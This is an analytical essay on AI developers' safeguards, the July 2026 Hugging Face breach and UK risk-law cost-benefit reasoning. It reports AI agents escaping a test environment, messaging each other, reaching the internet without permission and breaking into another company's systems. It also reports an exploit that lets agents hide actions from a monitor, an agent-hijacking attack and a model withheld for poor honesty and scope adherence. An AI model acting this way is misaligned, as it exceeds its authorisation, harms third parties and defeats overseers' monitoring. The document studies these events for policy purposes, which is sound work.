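An event like OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 normally leads to an investigation of schedules. OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks when AI agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI published a summary in August, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and a longer technical report. Axios concluded from the technical report that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warnings (*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). The table draws on the technical report.

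| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent leaving messages for others and reaching the internet without permission | In July, the leaders handling a related incident did not know how significant the messages were |
| 27 June | A security alert led to one of the cyber tests | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | Agents had taken control of an internal service | OpenAI took the service offline and made repairs |
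| 7 July | No new alert | OpenAI resumed its cyber tests |
| 19–20 July | Another alert, which OpenAI connected to Hugging Face | OpenAI stopped the tests |

The agents regained access to the internet on 8 July, a day after the tests resumed, and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. The sequence looks much like Columbia's, in that staff treated a warning as less serious than it was and activity resumed before anyone understood the problem. This resemblance is not evidence of schedule pressure, because a tired or badly informed engineer might make the same decision at a company with no deadlines.

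In its summary, OpenAI attributes the incident to the models' behaviour, internal tests that lacked the safeguards in customers' versions, and weaknesses in how staff passed on warnings. It does not cite pace, a rival, a release date or a shortage of time as a cause. It mentions pace only in describing its response, where it says it may slow the growth of its models' abilities if safeguards fall behind. OpenAI never intended to release the model mainly responsible, so a launch date for that model cannot explain the decision to continue.

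OpenAI's silence about pressure is weak evidence that there was none, since NASA's managers denied being under any. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation, to examine only 7 to 13 July, and that their analysis concentrated on how the agents worked together. The outside review therefore did not cover the decision of 27 June. A study of agents' messages also reveals little about what managers thought would happen if they delayed.

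In its 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic announced that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training. These steps show that Anthropic thought it needed time for repairs, but they do not establish that it had been going too fast before.

To find out whether pressure mattered, an investigator would ask who approved the restart on 7 July, what they knew about the earlier warnings, and whether any planned release depended on the results. The Columbia Board's experience suggests also interviewing junior staff separately from their managers. OpenAI says it is still reviewing the processes that shaped its response, so some of this may become public, but for now the claim that competition caused the breach is speculation.

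According to the published accounts, OpenAI was already using automated monitors before the incident to read the reasoning of many models in training and of most of its internal coding agents, but it did not run them on these tests. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. If OpenAI argued that monitoring these tests would have been too expensive or too slow, it would face the same difficulty as the Coal Board, because it was already taking the precaution elsewhere.

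## What one developer's safeguard does to rivals, regulators and costs

Once one company takes a precaution, others find it harder to call it impossible. The displacement formula leaves out effects like this because it holds the rival's behavior fixed. But the rival might copy the safeguard, or a regulator might require it of everyone once one company has shown that it works. The rival might also use the careful company's delay to overtake it.

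The table lists the benefits a company might bring about indirectly by acting alone.

| Effect | How it works | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of feasibility | One company runs the safeguard and stays in business | Rivals stop calling it impossible, or regulators cite it |
| Lower cost | The first company pays for the research and shares the results | Later adopters pay less for the same protection |
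| Higher benchmark | Regulators turn existing practice into a rule | A rule that copies the measure and would not otherwise exist |
| Pressure on rivals | Customers, staff and journalists compare companies | A rival follows soon afterwards, with no law or incident to explain it |
| Information about threats | The company learns how attacks work and warns others | Others repair a flaw because of the warning |
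| Time | A dangerous ability spreads later | Defenders finish repairs during the delay |

### Feasibility and cost

Anthropic has described what its ASL-3 safeguards cost, and OpenAI has now provided evidence that safeguards are feasible. In September 2026, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI had barred internet access by then. A competitor that called such isolation impractical would have to explain why OpenAI could do it.

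OpenAI used the pause to have teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found several previously unknown flaws, and during the exercise OpenAI also found one in Brotli, a data compression tool that much popular web software relies on. An attacker could use it to run code on a victim's system by sending malicious data. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but they did not release a new version until OpenAI told them about the flaw. Everyone who uses Brotli, possibly including OpenAI's competitors, got the fix for free.

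That is a small saving, and no developer seems to have published what a major safeguard cost the first company to adopt it and the second. In principle, a larger saving could oblige a rival to add a safeguard it could otherwise have refused. Take the £60 million filter from the earlier example, with a displacement rate of 0.9 and a disproportion factor of 5, which put the cost ceiling at £25 million. Suppose £40 million of the filter's yearly cost is research to keep up with new attacks, and the first company publishes that research. A rival with the same risks could then have the filter for £20 million, which is below its ceiling, so it would have to add it.

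### How safety frameworks spread

GovAI counts 11 other companies that have adopted frontier safety frameworks since Anthropic adopted one in 2023, and says many modelled theirs on Anthropic's. It also describes these frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's rules. This is the best example of one company's voluntary measure becoming a benchmark for regulators.

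Some companies would probably have published safety frameworks without Anthropic's example. METR had helped to develop the idea, so they could have got it from there. Sixteen companies also had a reason to publish frameworks because they promised governments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 that they would. That promise explains why a company wrote a framework but not why it resembled Anthropic's, so similar wording in later frameworks is better evidence of copying than the number of companies with frameworks.

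A framework also costs little compared with the safeguards it describes. Because SB 53 leaves much of the content to developers, the benchmark has risen more for publishing frameworks than for the protection they provide. A British regulator would face a further obstacle, because a measure that one company adopted last year is not well established, and HSE recognises an unwritten practice as good practice only if it is.

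Companies can also copy a rival that weakens its commitments. GovAI is concerned that others will do so after Anthropic's rewrite. That concern and Anthropic's hope of leading by example both assume that developers copy one another. A developer that claims credit for the safeguards its rivals copied should also accept some responsibility when they copy its exceptions.

### A pledge that a rival matched

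Embedded evaluators are outside researchers who work inside a company with access close to an employee's. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to having them. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded on 12 September by pledging that OpenAI would do the same.

Other companies endorsed the idea too. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, links to posts by Elon Musk and the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft, as well as the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI. But a company can endorse an idea without acting on it, and neither Google nor Musk's xAI seems to have announced a comparable programme since.

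Anthropic began to carry out its pledge within about five weeks. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR was getting employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, though not to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. It adds that Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and that METR can publicly challenge a redaction. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers published, so Anthropic seems to have made concessions during the negotiations.

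Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture is less convincing. Under the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions, evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. But Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, and Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

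On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR's first assessment covers one large training run. These are serious projects, but the access is much narrower than Altman promised. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded another safety research group, says none of the evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages.

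OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. Tomek Korbak, a safety employee whom OpenAI had fired, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise". Korbak had been the company's technical contact for the outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face breach, so he knows more than most about what access evaluators need, though he may have a grievance.

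OpenAI has kept part of its pledge. In September, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement. Mowshowitz thinks the November agreements plausibly satisfy the Accord, but not Altman's promise of employee-level access.

### Imitation or something else?

Anthropic's announcement is the obvious explanation for Altman's pledge, but OpenAI's programme has several other possible causes. OpenAI had tried the idea before Anthropic's pledge. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's internal monitoring system from 21 July to 11 August, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. That pilot began just after OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face.

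By November OpenAI was also under political and legal pressure. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that the assessments support its commitments under the White House Accord. California sued OpenAI the same week, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. The lawsuit is very unlikely to have led to the assessments, which must have taken more than a few days to negotiate, but the threat of a lawsuit might have.

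Other companies' behaviour could help separate these causes. If most of the Accord's signatories set up similar programmes, the Accord is probably the reason. If only OpenAI does, the likelier reasons are its own incidents and its rivalry with Anthropic, which would still be hard to tell apart.

Anthropic's example may have had more influence on the terms. In OpenAI's summer pilot, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what the company had redacted. Under the November agreement, Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions and can disclose if OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee told Apollo. A month earlier, Anthropic had given METR the right to challenge redactions. An evaluator that negotiates with two companies can show one what the other has accepted, which puts more specific pressure on a company than bad publicity does. The timing is consistent with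 Anthropic's influence, but evaluators were asking for more openness anyway.

### Information about threats

Rivals can learn from each other's tests. OpenAI reported in August 2025 that it and Anthropic had each run their own safety tests on the other's released models that summer and published the findings. Each company could see how its models failed on tests its own staff had not designed. OpenAI said GPT-5, which it launched after the tests, did better in areas such as resisting misuse, but that does not establish that Anthropic's tests caused the improvement.

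OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two flaws that government testers at CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. CAISI first thought nobody could exploit the flaws, but then combined them with a trick for hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken control of the systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI says this kind of collaboration raises standards across the industry. The company's fixes protect only its own customers, but a rival that read about the attack could check its own agents for the same weakness.

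Rivals will learn much less than OpenAI from the pilot review of its monitoring. METR and Redwood found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. Some secrecy is reasonable, because companies worry that evaluators will pass trade secrets to competitors, and publishing an exploit before anyone has fixed it would help attackers. But a company that keeps a finding secret cannot claim that the finding made other developers safer. It could send the details privately to rivals that use similar monitors.

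### Pauses and a shelved release

OpenAI's 11-day pause in September gave it time to repair its own systems. Although the pause came only weeks after Anthropic's, each company had enough reason to stop without the other's example. Both had disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, and OpenAI's pause followed a new incident of its own.

OpenAI also cancelled a release, the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* that the model failed safety and alignment tests, including on honesty. OpenAI said the model was not as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI released its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November,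 nearly two months after it held GPT-6.1 back.

OpenAI's decision to shelve the model shows that a leading developer can hold back a finished model in a close race. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI made a sacrifice for the public. Customers also dislike agents that exceed their instructions or misreport their work, so OpenAI might have acted for commercial reasons alone. A developer would sacrifice more if criminals' potential misuse led it to hold back a model that followed instructions and that customers wanted.

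The delay does not seem to have weakened OpenAI's competitive position. The company says that GPT-6.2 beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost, and it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. But OpenAI chose which test to advertise, and nobody knows how many customers it would have gained with an October release. It had also postponed its stock market listing until 2027, possibly for unrelated reasons. Still, OpenAI released a competitive model after losing two months, so it is a poor example of a developer that could not risk waiting.

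### The backfire argument in full

A developer that makes the backfire argument accepts that its safeguard affects other companies but expects the effect to be bad. In the version that Anthropic gives, a careful company that pauses leaves the least careful to set the pace, and loses its ability to do safety research and to influence the industry. To conclude that a particular safeguard would leave the world less safe, a developer needs to show that:

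- the safeguard would cost it enough time or custom to lose ground
- the companies that gained would be less careful
- those companies would not slow down or adopt the safeguard themselves
- other people would not make up for the research and influence it lost
- the danger added in these ways would exceed the danger the safeguard removed

Some safeguards barely slow a company down. Anthropic put its ASL-3 protections in place in May 2025, and Bloomberg still described it as one of the two leading AI start-ups in November 2026, days before its stock market debut. Anthropic might have grown faster without the protections, and its success does not show that every company could do the same. But a developer that predicts a weapons filter would make it lose its lead has to explain why that did not happen to Anthropic.

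Which company gains matters just as much. OpenAI and Anthropic are each other's closest rivals, and both have safeguards against weapons misuse, so the total risk may hardly change if customers switch from one to the other during a short pause. The argument is stronger if a careless company is close behind. The least protected rivals are probably the makers of open-weight models, which trail the best closed models by roughly four to seven months on most estimates. An 11-day pause would use up less than a tenth of a four-month lead, but a six-month pause could use up all of it. A careless company with a closed model might be closer, but the developer would need evidence about that specific company.

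Rivals also sometimes respond to a safeguard, as Altman's pledge shows, although OpenAI has so far delivered less than it promised. There is no similar evidence for long pauses, and a company that is behind may see a rival's pause as a chance to catch up. GovAI argues instead that a pause would have credibly signalled that a company took the risks seriously, and could have prompted others to act together. The 2026 pauses are weak evidence either way, because they were short and the incidents behind them were alarming enough to prompt action by themselves.

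The claim about lost research is partly right. METR and Redwood found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring without building frontier models themselves, but only because OpenAI gave them access. A company that had fallen years behind would have no comparable system to study. But a short pause can help research, as with OpenAI's break-out tests. A developer that expects rivals to quickly replace its dangerous product should also ask whether they would replace its safety research, since it would be odd if they replaced the product but not the research.

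According to GovAI, a strict promise can also backfire by giving a company's staff a reason to conclude that a model hasn't passed a danger threshold, because passing it would force the company to pause. Anthropic used this to justify its rewrite. But the problem comes from letting the company judge its own models, and the company could reduce it while keeping the promise by having embedded evaluators who can publish their disagreement.

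A developer that sincerely believes the backfire argument has a strong reason to support a law that requires every developer to add the safeguard, because rivals then couldn't take the lead by leaving it out. GovAI says Anthropic's lobbying seems to lag behind what the company's own logic suggests, though it recognises that the political climate makes such lobbying difficult. A company that used the argument to avoid a safeguard and then opposed a law requiring it would be much less believable.

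### Cheap filters and long pauses

The backfire argument depends on how far a safeguard sets a developer back against its rivals, so it applies far more to a long pause than to a filter that causes little delay. Suppose that a careless rival in the lead would add £100 million of risk. This figure and the others in the table are invented.

| Measure | Risk removed | Chance that it puts the careless rival ahead | Average risk added | Net effect |
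|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap filter | £5 million | 1% | £1 million | £4 million less risk |
| Two months of testing | £20 million | 5% | £5 million | £15 million less risk |
| One-year pause | £40 million | 60% | £60 million | £20 million more risk |

The pause is six times as long as the testing but removes only twice as much risk, because testers tend to find the most obvious problems first. The chance of losing the lead also rises steeply once the delay is longer than the lead itself. With these figures, the pause would increase overall risk if it had more than a 40% chance of putting the careless rival ahead.

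This does not rule out every long pause. If the model were so dangerous that a year's work on it would remove £500 million of risk, the pause would be worth making even if the careless rival were certain to take the lead. The argument can also count against some filters. A filter that refused a tenth of all ordinary requests might drive customers to a careless company even if it didn't delay the release. But a developer can't use figures for a year-long pause to justify leaving out a filter.

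### Can a reasonable-practicability assessment count indirect effects?

HSE instructs firms to count all the reduction in risk to workers, the public and "the wider community", and its inspectors check that firms have not underestimated the benefits. Read literally, this includes harm that a safeguard prevents by changing what another company does. But HSE's checklist does not include such benefits, and HSE was probably thinking of people who live near a chemical plant.

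Under HSE's wider principles, however, a firm has to assess only the risks it can control or mitigate through its own operations. A developer controls whether it reports a flaw in Brotli, but not whether a rival copies its filter. A court might therefore count the harm a developer prevents by sharing what it learns, but treat the rival's decision as too remote.

But the developer would have trouble defending a rule that ignored both the harm rivals add and the harm they prevent. If the law looks only at the developer's own undertaking, the developer must add the £60 million filter, whatever rivals do. It can avoid this only by persuading the court to consider total risk and subtract the £45 million of harm a year, out of £50 million, that would move to a rival's model. If the court counts that harm, the developer can hardly object when the prosecution raises the harm that rivals prevent because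 of the filter.

With both counted, the duty holder needs

cost > disproportion factor × (net benefit + indirect harm averted)

to justify leaving the filter out. At a displacement rate of 0.9 the net benefit is £5 million. Suppose the filter reveals new methods of attack, and by reporting them the developer prevents £3 million of harm a year elsewhere. Suppose there is also a one in ten chance that the rival copies the filter and so prevents £40 million of the £45 million that had moved to its model. That is worth another £4 million on average. The indirect benefit is £7 million, and the ceiling becomes 5 × (£5 million + £7 million), or £60 million. The cost no longer exceeds the ceiling, so the developer has to keep the filter.

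If the court accepted only the £3 million from reporting attacks, the ceiling would be £40 million and the developer could still drop the safeguard. The result also depends on the factor. An indirect benefit of £1 million would be enough to require the safeguard at a factor of 10, but £25 million would be needed at a factor of 2.

The £4 million depends on the rival still being able to add a filter. If the criminals had moved to an open-weight model they had already downloaded, its maker could not have added a filter to their copies. The indirect benefit would then have had to come from something else, such as warnings to the companies under attack or safeguards in the maker's next model.

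An assessor also has to avoid counting the same benefit twice. If the first company shows that a filter is feasible, and a regulator therefore requires a rival to add one, the rival's filter still counts only once. If the rival would have added the filter a year later anyway, the first company can take credit for only that year. A delay before the benefit arrives matters less, because HSE does not allow firms to discount future safety benefits by more than 1.5% a year. At that rate, £40 million of harm prevented three years from now still counts as about £38 million today.

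The backfire argument belongs in the same calculation, as a negative indirect effect. If the filter created a 2% chance that a careless rival would get ahead and add £100 million of risk, the filter's benefit would fall by £2 million, the ceiling would fall to £50 million and the developer would be excused. Both this 2% chance and a one in ten chance that a rival will copy a filter are easy to assert and very hard to prove, so a court that demanded evidence for one should demand it for the other. Under section 40 of the 1974 Act, the developer would have to persuade the court that the whole calculation came out in its favour.
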